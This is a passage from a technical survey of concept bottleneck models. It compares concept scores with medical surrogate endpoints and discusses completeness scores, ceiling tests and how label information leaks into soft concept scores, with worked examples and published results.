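Even the "true" concept values may reflect something other than the concept. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) describes a CUB photograph of a pelagic cormorant in which the colours and reflections seem to have misled the annotator. The annotator was certain that the bird had a green back, but the average rating for the species was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. An encoder trained on such annotations could learn to score anything in green light highly for "green back".

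Bahadori and Heckerman replaced each annotation with an average for the species and trained the encoder on those values. They used the label as an instrument, a variable related to the concept but not to the confounder. The share of test images with the correct species among the model's top five guesses rose from 39.5% to 49.3%.

This only works if lighting and background are unrelated to species, which is doubtful for birds that people usually photograph over water. The averages may also increase leakage. If black wings average 0.93 in one species and 0.85 in another, an encoder trained to reproduce these numbers has to distinguish the species, although both values round to "present". We therefore can't tell from the gain in accuracy whether the scores became better measurements of the concepts.

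### Freedman's proportion explained

Long before these studies, statisticians had tried to express the quality of a surrogate as a single percentage. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed fitting two models of the outcome, one with the treatment alone and one with the treatment and the surrogate. If β is the treatment's effect in the first model and β_S its effect in the second, the proportion explained is

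PE = 1 − β_S / β.

If the surrogate captures the whole effect, as Prentice required, β_S is zero and the proportion is 100%.

One estimate of the proportion explained comes from a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men. Over about seven years, 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the treated group had a heart attack or died of heart disease. The drug's effect on the log odds of these events was −0.261, and −0.131 after adjusting for cholesterol. Cholesterol therefore explained an estimated 50% of the effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%.

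The interval is so wide because the proportion divides by the treatment effect, which was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated that with an effect of four standard errors and a surrogate that truly explained all of it, a trial would have at most a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than half of the effect, and at most a 25% chance of showing more than three quarters. Buyse and Molenberghs add that if researchers could measure the treatment's effect on the true outcome precisely, they would no longer need a surrogate. In their trial of interferon for eye disease, the estimated proportion was 45%, with an interval from −30% to 435%.

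More data would narrow the interval, but the true proportion can lie outside 0 to 100%. For the pill, the total effect is zero, so the proportion is undefined, even though both paths matter. If the indirect effect were −1 instead of −2, the total effect would be +1 and the proportion explained by pregnancy would be −100%. Agniel, Parast and Hejblum (2020), in *Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers*, give conditions that keep the proportion between 0 and 100%. The effect that remains after accounting for the surrogate must have the same sign as the total effect and must not exceed it.

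The proportion also depends on how one models the outcome. Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau (2025), in *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis*, note that a surrogate may explain a large proportion of the effect on the death rate but a different proportion of the effect on the chance of survival. They add that the ratio lacks a causal interpretation, because other factors may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect avoids this objection but requires the strong assumptions of mediation analysis.

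Buyse and Molenberghs recommended replacing the proportion explained with two numbers. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association measures how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients on the same treatment. In the eye trial, the relative effect was 0.94 (interval 0.20 to 3.15). The adjusted association was strong, with the odds of later vision loss about 18.5 times as high in patients with early loss (interval 8.9 to 38.8).

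When the surrogate and the outcome are both normally distributed and on a standard scale, the proportion explained combines these two numbers:

PE = ρ / RE,

where ρ is the correlation between surrogate and outcome within a treatment group. If ρ is 0.8 and the treatment affects the outcome half as much as the surrogate, the proportion is 160%. This is neither an error in the data nor a sign of an unusually good surrogate.

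### One change, three percentages

We can calculate the proportion exactly for the three-feature example, where the model decides by majority among the named concepts a and b and the unnamed feature u. The model decides 1 for one of the four combinations of a and b when u is 0, and for three of them when u is 1. Switching u from 0 to 1 therefore raises the average decision from 0.25 to 0.75, an effect of 0.5.

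To adjust for the concept scores, we hold them fixed while u changes, which also fixes the decision. The adjusted effect is 0, so the scores explain 1 − 0/0.5 = 100% of the effect.

To adjust for the true concept values, we hold a and b fixed instead. They did not change with u, so the average effect is still 0.5, and the true concept values explain 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0% of it. Both percentages are correct, but we need the second to see that the named concepts had nothing to do with the change.

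A statistician who could only observe the model might get a third answer. No pair of scores occurs with both values of u, so the statistician can't compare decisions directly at fixed scores and has to rely on a fitted model. A linear regression of the decision on the three features gives −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5u. The score for a is 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3u, so we can replace 0.5a with the score minus (0.1 + 0.3u), which leaves 0.2u in the equation. According to the regression, the scores therefore explain 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 60% of the effect. The true figure is 100%, and the error comes entirely from fitting a straight line to a decision that jumps from 0 to 1.

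The relative effect here depends on which edit is made. Changing a raises the average score for a by 0.5 and the average decision by 0.5, a ratio of 1. Changing u raises the same score by 0.3 and the decision by 0.5, a ratio of about 1.7. A ratio estimated from one kind of edit would therefore give the wrong prediction for the other.

### When the order matters

So far only u has changed. Most pairs of real images differ in both named concepts and other features, and for those pairs the share of the effect that passes through the concepts may not have a unique value.

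Changing (a, b, u) from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1) flips the decision from 0 to 1, but changing either a or u alone would also flip it. Whichever we change first therefore accounts for the whole effect, and the other adds nothing. The share of the effect that passes through the named concepts is 100% if we change the named concept a first and 0% if we change u first.

The two definitions of the natural indirect effect correspond to these two orders. Pearl's version changes a while u is 0, and gives 1. Tanner and colleagues' version changes a after u has become 1, and gives 0. Under Pearl's definitions the direct effect is also 1, so the direct and indirect effects add up to twice the total effect.

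A common remedy is to average each feature's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. In this example a and u get 50% each. But they would also get 50% each if b were 0, when the situation is quite different:

| | Neither changed | Only a changed | Only u changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

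Either change is enough when *b* is 1, but both are necessary when *b* is 0. Whether correcting *a* would change the decision therefore depends on which row applies, and the 50% figure can't be used to determine that. Reporting all four decisions is more informative, although the number of combinations doubles with every additional feature.

Rountree and colleagues use this kind of averaging to measure how much each concept, such as "climb" or "dive", contributes in networks that fly a simulated aircraft. In their design, the concepts that were present carried 94.5% of the measured effect, compared with 50.0% in an earlier design whose concept accuracy was nearly as high. However, they measured each concept's contribution while its own label stayed the same and another concept changed. Their design represents a concept as a list of numbers that can also express how the concept appears, so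 a concept can affect the output without switching between present and absent. A reader who sees only the labels would miss such effects, which should be zero under concept capture.

For CUB they used a simpler test without orderings, setting each concept to absent in turn and recording how much the output changed. In a standard concept bottleneck model, the concepts that were present produced 41.6% of the summed changes, and those already labelled absent produced 58.4%. The model got 97.7% of the concepts right, so mistaken scores probably don't account for all of the absent concepts' share. If the label predictor takes soft scores, setting a correctly scored absent concept to zero lowers its score only slightly, for example from 0.1 to 0. Together, many such small scores may have influenced the output more than the concepts a user would see listed as present.

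### Surrogates off the causal path

As Agniel and colleagues explain, a good surrogate only has to capture the treatment's effect on the outcome; it need not be a mediator through which the effect operates. Suppose an antibiotic clears an infection, which both saves lives and brings down a fever that is itself harmless. Temperature could then be an excellent surrogate for survival in trials of antibiotics, even though cooling patients with ice would not improve their survival.

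The same can happen inside a concept layer. Suppose black wings and black tails always occur together in a set of birds, and the model gives both concepts the same score. If the label predictor uses the wing score and ignores the tail score, the two scores still predict the decision equally well. Any statistical test on those birds would rate them as equally good surrogates, even though the tail score has no effect on the decision. Overwriting the scores one at a time would show which one the label predictor uses.

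A mediator can also be a poor surrogate for the outcome. In the example, pregnancy lies on a causal path from the pill to blood clots, but the pill has no overall effect on the number of clots. Researchers who counted only pregnancies in a trial would conclude that the pill prevents clots.

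## Whether the concepts are enough to decide the task

A model can decide correctly from its named concepts only if they contain enough information about the label. For example, if the concepts leave out the one marking that separates two species, nobody can use them to tell the species apart, however accurately the model scores the other concepts.

A concept set is complete for a task if the input contains no further information about the label once the true concept values are known:

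I(Y; X | C) = 0.

This is the label capture condition, written in terms of mutual information. It fails by half a bit in the three-feature example, so a and b are an incomplete set.

"Task leakage" is used in different senses. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses it for any case in which I(Y; X | C) is above zero. Espinosa Zarlenga uses it for a concept score that contains more information about the label than the true concept value does. A missing annotation is task leakage in the first sense even if no model exploits it.

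### The completeness score

Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, so researchers usually measure completeness with accuracy instead. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the score

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance).

A_model is the accuracy of an existing network, A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy possible using only the concept scores. A score of 0 means the concepts allow no better accuracy than guessing, and a score of 1 means they allow the same accuracy as the network.

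Yeh and colleagues searched a trained network's internal activations for directions that could serve as concepts, rather than starting from human annotations. They scored each concept by how closely its direction matched the activations for each part of the input, and set low scores to zero. To find A_concepts, they trained a small network to rebuild the activations from these scores, then passed the rebuilt activations through the rest of the original network.

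They first tested the method on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. Users who looked at the examples closest to each discovered concept identified all five shapes. With the other methods, users identified between 2.75 and 3.9 on average. On film reviews, where the original network was 90% accurate, four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Two of these concepts consisted mostly of negative phrases, with words like "worst", and the other two mostly of positive ones, with words like "excellent", so they nearly restated the label, which makes a high score easy to get.

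The score also measures agreement with the true labels, although it is meant to explain the network's predictions. Concepts that allow 90% accuracy could score 1 even if the mistakes fall on completely different reviews from the network's.

One missing concept can make all the others useless for predicting the label. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a label that is 1 when an odd number of independent concepts are present, each with probability one half. Someone who knows every concept except one can only guess the label, so the completeness score is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

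### True values or model scores

In the three-feature example, guessing is 50% accurate and the model is 100% accurate. The true values of a and b allow 75% accuracy, so the completeness score is

(0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

If we use the model's own concept scores instead, we can recover every label, because the score for a also reveals u. A_concepts is then 100% and the completeness score is 1. The concepts are the same in both calculations, so the higher score is due entirely to leakage. To find out whether the named concepts suffice, we need the completeness score computed from true concept values.

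Some published scores are of a different kind. For example, *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses the formula to compare each concept-based model with an opaque baseline. A model could do well on this comparison because its concepts are informative or because its concept scores leak other information about the task.

The inflation can be large enough to give meaningless concepts a high completeness score. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used random strings of letters as concepts. The target scores came from a vision-language model, which can rate how well an image matches any piece of text. Models with a linear encoder and a linear label predictor were over 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, compared with 91.3% for a classifier working directly from the image features. By the formula above, the random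 strings would have a completeness score of about 0.93. Adding a non-linear step to the encoder reduced accuracy with random strings to roughly 60%, which would still give a score of about 0.65.

It also helps to know the accuracies behind the score. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) reports that a linear classifier given the true values of the 112 CUB concepts identified every bird correctly, while an ordinary network working from the photographs was 68.6% accurate. The completeness score would therefore be about 1.46. It exceeds 1 because the classifier was given the concepts and didn't have to recognise them in a photograph, which is the hard part of the task. Like Freedman's proportion explained, the completeness score is a ratio that can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

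Accuracy is also a coarser measure than mutual information. In the three-feature example, someone who knows only a can guess that the label equals a and be right 75% of the time. Learning b as well raises the information about the label from 0.19 to 0.5 bits, but the completeness score stays at 0.5. Knowing b makes some guesses certain and others no better than a coin toss, so the average accuracy is still 75%.

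### The ceiling test

The best accuracy from true concept values is a ceiling for any model that uses only the named concepts. As in the three-feature example, a model that beats it must be using something else, unless it scored higher by chance on a small test set.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this into a measure of leakage:

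Λ = max(A_model − A_ceiling, 0).

They adapted it from an earlier definition based on classification loss. They exclude models with a declared side channel, since those models can exceed the ceiling openly. Their main test used FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, with eight concepts such as "clothes" and "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as tops, so these concepts can't separate them. The table gives the results for this and three other tasks. For CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell whether the person is smiling.

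| Task | Named concepts | Ceiling | Plain concept bottleneck model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 8 | 60.0% | 91.2% | 92.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 11 | 100% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| CelebA | 7 | 84.5% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| CUB | 112 | 100% | 73.8% | 74.9% |

With eight concepts, the plain model beats the ceiling by 31 percentage points, so it must be getting most of the missing information from somewhere other than the true concept values. Adding three concepts about the season in which people wear each garment raises the ceiling to 100%. The model's accuracy barely changes, but the test can no longer detect leakage, even if the model still uses the same extra information.

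Kalampalikis and colleagues proposed a design called CREAM, in which the developer specifies which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class. The network has no connections for the other pairs. They tested the parts of the design separately on the eight-concept task, without a side channel:

- Restricting only the links between concepts left accuracy at 90.3%, so Λ was 30.3 points.
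- Also making mutually exclusive concepts compete, so that their scores sum to 1, reduced Λ to 7.6 points, although the results varied widely between runs.
- Restricting the links from concepts to classes brought accuracy down to about 57% and Λ to zero, with or without the other restrictions.

Leakage can occur even when Λ is zero. In the earlier variant of the three-feature example, the true label is 1 only when a and b are both 1. The ceiling is 100% and the model is 75% accurate, so Λ is zero even though the model's decisions depend on u.

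Real models can leak even more without exceeding the ceiling, because they have to recognise the concepts themselves. When Marcou and colleagues cut CUB to 22 concepts, the ceiling was 84.9%. A model restricted to hard scores reached 47.9%, while a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, reached 64.8% with about the same concept accuracy. The 17-point difference suggests that the lists contain extra information, but the ceiling test misses it because 64.8% is still below the ceiling. The test did detect leakage in the same kind of model on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, after they cut its 85 concepts to nine, where the model reached 91.9% against a ceiling of 76.2%.

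The test can also indicate leakage where there is none if the estimated ceiling is too low. Kalampalikis et al. and Marcou et al. both estimated the ceiling with a linear classifier. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, and all four combinations are equally common. The best linear rule gets three of the four right, for a ceiling of 75%. A model with a non-linear label predictor could get all four right from perfect concept scores, and would appear to leak by 25 points. With only a few concepts, one can avoid this error by finding the most common label for each combination of true concept values. With many concepts, most combinations are too rare for that, so the practical substitute is a flexible classifier tested on new data.

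Varying λ, the weight on concept errors in joint training, can also help show whether the concepts are enough for the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes an experiment that left out one of a task's three concepts. With a small λ, the model appeared to pass extra information through the remaining two, but with a large λ its accuracy fell well below that of an ordinary network. Parisini and colleagues similarly found that models with incomplete concept sets were about as accurate as models with complete sets at low λ and lost accuracy only at high λ. High accuracy at a low λ is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are complete.

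### Complete but ignored, incomplete but used

A model can ignore a complete set of concepts or base its decisions faithfully on an incomplete one. The 11 FashionMNIST concepts, for example, determine every label, but a model can still ignore them. Kalampalikis and colleagues gave some of their models a declared side channel and measured how much of each model's predictive power came from the concepts. To keep this share high, they switched the side channel off at random during training. When they almost never switched it off, the share fell below half. If the share is close to zero, changing the concepts has no effect on the decision, so even a complete list of concepts doesn't explain it.

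The version of CREAM without a side channel is a likely example of the opposite case. With the eight incomplete concepts, it predicted 99.1% of the concepts correctly but only 57.1% of the labels, just under the ceiling of 60%. If it uses only the named concepts, as its design intends, the concept "tops" correctly explains why it chose a T-shirt over trousers. Its choice of a T-shirt over a pullover has no explanation because it is a guess. The explanation it does give is still faithful, and the low accuracy comes from the incomplete concept set.

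### How complete real concept sets are

The benchmarks give a misleading impression of completeness. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB and 22 used AwA2. Marcou and colleagues point out that both are complete because people assigned the concepts by species, so the values encode the species. This is little evidence that the concepts visible in a particular photograph would identify the animal. Researchers have therefore tested many of these models on tasks where the ceiling is 100%, which makes the ceiling test useless.

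Espinosa Zarlenga calls incompleteness "the typical case" outside such benchmarks, because annotation is expensive and it's hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the problem for models that predict how long a machine will keep working. Engineers don't know every way a complex machine can degrade, and they often lack labels for the ways they do know.

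Even a long list of annotations may not be enough to decide the task. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the recorded gender of people in CelebA from 39 other attributes. For all five types of model they tested, a linear classifier predicted gender better from the model's concept scores than from the annotated values of all 39 attributes. The scores evidently contained information about gender that the annotations lacked, at least in a form a linear classifier could use.

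A concept set can also be complete for the training data but incomplete for new data. *Measuring What Matters* includes a task of classifying fictional robots into two types, where one relevant feature is whether the feet are pointy or flat. The simulated annotators described the feet by the six specific shapes they had seen. In the test data, 40% of the robots had a new foot shape, so all six concepts were absent. Even with every concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. A model with the general concept of foot shape classified 91% of the robots with new foot shapes correctly and 93% of the others.

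Developers increasingly ask language models to write the concept list, but the resulting lists are not reliably complete. Debole and colleagues note that they can include concepts that are irrelevant or not visible in an image. Tapli and colleagues achieved 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet100 using concepts written by GPT-3, compared with 91.3% using the image features directly. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, the figures were 33.6% and 47.3%.

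Espinosa Zarlenga takes such gaps as evidence that the generated concepts lack information present in the images. This inference is plausible but uncertain, because the accuracies come from a model's concept scores. Poor scoring or training could also cause a gap, and leakage could hide one. Tapli and colleagues raised the ImageNet100 figure to 85.5% just by training the label predictor to imitate the more accurate classifier, so at least three points of the gap were not due to missing concepts. Measuring the ceiling properly would require people to annotate the generated concepts, an expense that developers use language models to avoid.

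## How extra information gets into concept scores

A plain concept bottleneck model with only eight concepts exceeded the ceiling by 31 points on the clothing pictures, so its scores must have contained information that those concepts leave out.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values can't distinguish them. But the encoder can score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor can compare the two scores to tell the animals apart.

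### Why training rewards leakage

Some invented numbers show how cheap this is. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and the model gives both concepts a score of 0.95 in every picture. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a score of s for a present concept costs −ln s, so the concept loss is

−2 ln 0.95 = 0.1026.

The label predictor can only guess, which costs ln 2 = 0.693. Now suppose the encoder gives cats 0.96 for fur and 0.94 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse. The concept loss becomes

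−ln 0.96 − ln 0.94 = 0.1027,

while the label loss can fall almost to zero, provided the label predictor is sensitive enough to a difference of 0.02. In joint training, λ would have to exceed about 6,000 before the extra concept loss outweighed the gain.

A true concept value is either 0 or 1, so it can hold at most one bit. A score can take any value in between, and each extra decimal place lets it distinguish ten times as many cases. Concept accuracy doesn't measure these differences, because 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 all round to 1.

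Leakage can reduce the total loss even when the concepts are complete. Suppose the label is 1 when at least one of two concepts, a and b, is present. In an image with only b, the score for a is 0.05 and the label predictor gives the correct label a probability of 70%. Raising the score for a to 0.2 increases the concept loss by 0.17. If this also raises the probability of the correct label to 90%, the label loss falls by 0.25. The total loss then falls at λ = 1 but not at λ = 2. At λ = 0.1, the same drop in label loss would outweigh the penalty for raising the score even to 0.49, which still rounds to 0.

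In an image with neither concept, the label is 0, and a higher score for concept *a* would increase both losses. Among images without *a*, the scores for *a* are therefore higher when the label is 1 than when it is 0. Weaker concept supervision allows a larger gap. Parisini and colleagues found this dependence on the label in their toy task with the same OR rule.

A small λ and a missing concept can both cause leakage. So can a label predictor that is too simple for the task. For example, if the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, a linear predictor can't compute it from the true concept values, but the encoder can compute it and include it in the scores. Leakage is also easier when scores can hold more information, especially when a model represents each concept by a list of numbers.

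### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained joint models on the knee x-rays, each with only one of the ten clinical signs as a concept. These models had root mean square errors between 0.44 and 0.50 of a grade. A label predictor given the true value of the same sign had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the sign. A joint model with all ten signs had an error of 0.42, only slightly lower than the single-sign joint models.

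Each of these scores therefore predicted the grade better than the true value of the sign it was named after. Margeloiu and colleagues attributed this to joint training and suggested that only independent training might work as intended. The errors of their sequential models were much closer to those of the comparison, but still slightly lower for nine of the ten signs.

A few weeks later, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that information also leaks in sequential training. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit pictures, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". After freezing the encoder, they trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. Both concepts were false for every remaining picture, so a predictor given the true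 concept values could be no more than 50% accurate, but the one given the encoder's scores reached 69%.

The encoder's training did not reward it for separating odd from even digits. But a soft score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and some digits look more like a four than others. The score for "is a four" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the main direction in which the images vary. A classifier given only that position can tell odd from even 86% of the time.

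Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the effect to points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and the concept is present in the upper two. If the encoder simply uses a point's height as its logit, the cluster centres get these scores:

| Height | True concept value | Label | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
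| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The concept doesn't help predict the label, since each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. But the soft score differs for each cluster, so it reveals the label. When Lockhart and colleagues trained models on such points, the label predictor was 86% accurate with soft scores and 50% accurate with hard ones.

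The amount of extra information that leaks into the scores depends on details of the network unrelated to the concepts. In another toy task, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the label could be predicted with 74.5% accuracy from the true concept values. Using the scores instead, accuracy was 95.9% when the encoder's outputs could be any real number and 89.5% when a sigmoid limited them to between 0 and 1. They therefore caution against treating a score's usefulness as evidence that the concept is related to the label. For example, a score for "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors themselves did not.

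They tested the effect of a missing concept by training models on a version of the three-feature example, where the label depended on whether each of three quantities was positive. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A network given the true values of the two quantities used as concepts predicted the label with an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained concept bottleneck model reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck model's two concept scores also predicted the missing quantity with an AUC of about 0.75.

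Even with all three concepts named, each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of about 0.65. Scores can therefore leak information about other concepts as well as about the label. In a further experiment, forcing the scores to be uncorrelated did not eliminate this leakage, because uncorrelated variables can still share information.

### What rounding fixes and what it loses

The obvious remedy is to give the label predictor hard scores. Havasi and colleagues recommended this but noted that hard models are often less accurate than soft ones, even when the concepts are complete.

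One reason is that an ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose a bird's belly is either red or rufous, and the encoder gives each a probability of one half. If the model draws the two values independently, the belly will be both colours in a quarter of the draws and neither in another quarter. A soft label predictor can learn what two scores of 0.5 mean, but a hard one receives these impossible combinations as input.

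Havasi and colleagues therefore built an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts one after another and bases each prediction on the earlier ones. Once it has sampled "red", for example, it can rule out "rufous". The model samples 200 complete lists of hard values this way and averages the resulting decisions. The table gives their results on CUB, where they counted an image's concepts as correct only if all 112 were right.

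| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

At λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues had used for birds, the joint model identified 82% of the birds but got the full list of concepts right for only one in a thousand. The autoregressive model identified almost as many birds and predicted their concepts far more accurately, but its training took 200 passes through the data instead of 60, and each pass took about 1.6 times as long.

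The high concept accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because every bird of a species has the same concept values in this dataset, so getting all 112 right amounts to recognising the species. An autoregressive encoder might infer the species from the first few concepts and fill in the rest with values typical of that species, without checking them in the photograph.

Rounding also discards potentially useful information about the encoder's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues constructed a case in which the concept is impossible to determine for every point with label 0 and clear for every point with label 1. Because a score near 0.5 indicates label 0, soft scores gave 99.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for hard scores. A radiologist might want a model to treat a doubtful bone spur differently from an obvious one.

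To recover some of this uncertainty, they switched off random parts of the encoder, rounded its scores, and averaged the results over many repetitions. The rounded score varies between repetitions only when the concept is doubtful. Accuracy rose to 95.2% in the uncertain case but stayed at 50% for the four clusters in the table above, where any improvement would have been leakage.

It's debatable whether the 95.2% is free of leakage. The encoder's uncertainty carries information about the image that the true concept value does not contain, so it counts as leakage under the strict definition. But it also seems to be a legitimate part of a concept score, since a person would expect a score of 0.5 to mean "unsure". Removing all information beyond the true value would also remove this uncertainty.

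*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage more narrowly, as the information about the label that soft scores add to hard ones. Under this definition, hard models cannot leak. But hard scores can still be wrong, and their errors can carry information about the label. If an encoder misses the tail more often in dogs than in cats, a hard score of "no tail" is evidence for a dog, even though both animals have tails.

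Many hard scores together can also say a lot about an image. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random ones by cutting the space of digit images in two at random places, and again asked a model to tell odd from even:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard scores | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

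The hard scores here do not necessarily leak in the strict sense, since even perfectly predicted random concepts would reveal roughly where an image lies. Good accuracy from hard scores therefore does not show that the concepts are meaningful.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes to detect such cases by deleting the concepts that contribute most to the decision. A model that relies on a few relevant concepts should quickly lose accuracy. A linear model with random "concepts" was still about 90% accurate on a set of flower photographs after the top tenth of its concepts were deleted. But the test is hard to interpret on its own, because a faithful model with several overlapping concepts would also lose little accuracy.

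### A task the concepts can't solve

Almudévar and colleagues built tasks in which the concepts contain very little information about the label, so that leakage would be easy to see. They used two collections of artificial pictures, MPI3D and Shapes3D, in which every feature of the scene is known.

In both tasks, the model has to name the shape of an object. For MPI3D, the concepts are the object's colour and size, the background colour and the height of the camera. The object's horizontal position is not a concept, but the researchers kept only pictures in which the concepts and the horizontal position together determine the shape. For Shapes3D, the concepts are the object's colour and size. The colours of the floor and walls supply the rest of the information needed to determine the shape.

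Every concept-based model they tested got 100% of the concepts right. Their accuracy at naming the shape was very different:

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Plain concept bottleneck model | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Autoregressive model with hard scores | 24.2% | 29.7% |

The autoregressive model makes no concept errors, so its hard scores equal the true concept values. Its accuracy is therefore a good estimate of the ceiling, and the plain model's accuracy is more than 70 points higher on both tasks. A second model that decides from hard scores has the same accuracy as the autoregressive model.

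The plain model could have inferred the shape from the object's position or the colour of the walls. But the object is visible in the picture, so the encoder could instead have recognised its shape and put that directly into the scores for colour and size. In either case, an explanation that lists the object's colour and size does not account for the decision.

The scores also contained information that was useless for the task. In Shapes3D, knowing the scores removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about the room's orientation, which is unrelated to the label. Training neither rewards nor penalizes keeping such information, and neural networks often keep it. So removing the reward for leaking extra information into the scores doesn't guarantee that they will be free of it.

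These results support the argument of Almudévar and colleagues that the usual training only requires each score to predict its concept. In their terms, the score is a sufficient representation of the concept but need not be a minimal one, which would contain no other information.

### A penalty on everything else

Their remedy, which pulls each score towards a fixed target and adds noise, is called a minimal concept bottleneck model. The target, tⱼ, is 3 if concept j is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty is

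γ · ½ (gⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²,

where gⱼ(x) is the encoder's output for the concept and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The noise has a variance of 1. With this noise, the average of ½ (gⱼ(x) − tⱼ)² is an upper limit on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information in the score beyond the true concept value (in units of 1.44 bits). If every output equals its target, nothing leaks.

The noise is essential because a label predictor could otherwise exploit arbitrarily small departures from the target. In the cats and dogs example, scores of 0.94 and 0.96 correspond to logits about 0.43 apart. With noise of this size, that difference could convey at most about 0.03 bits per score, whereas telling cats from dogs takes one bit.

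The penalty reduced task accuracy as intended:

| Penalty | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (γ = 1) | 92.7% | 100.0% |
| Medium (γ = 3) | 46.0% | 32.2% |
| Strong (γ = 5) | 24.9% | 30.1% |

With the strong penalty, the models were about as accurate as those with hard scores, and tests found no remaining information about the unnamed features. The weak penalty also removed much of that information, but the Shapes3D model still classified every shape correctly, so a small amount of leakage can apparently be enough to solve a task.

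The results were less clear on photographs. For CUB, the researchers used 12 randomly chosen groups of concepts and left out the rest. The strong penalty lowered species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, but concept accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.8%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 70.5%. But the scores still reduced uncertainty about the omitted attributes by 17.6%, compared with 18.5% without the penalty. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information remains difficult for such varied images.

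They argue that the lower task accuracy should not count against the method, because it means the model relies less on unnamed information. This is right if the scores are meant to explain the decision. A developer who mainly wants correct decisions would still see the lower accuracy as a drawback, and would have to find better concepts to recover it.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that a different penalty reduced leakage and made models more accurate. The penalty limits the total information the concept layer has about the image while preserving information about the label. The two findings are compatible. Two of the paper's three datasets, CUB and AwA2, have complete concept sets, so a model can predict the label without leaked information. When the concepts are incomplete, a penalty that preserves information about the label could also preserve the leakage.

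### Accurate scores from the wrong part of the image

A concept score can be accurate and free of leakage but still depend on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) found that models could predict the colour of a bird's tail even when the tail was covered up in the photograph. The encoder apparently inferred the colour from the head or body.

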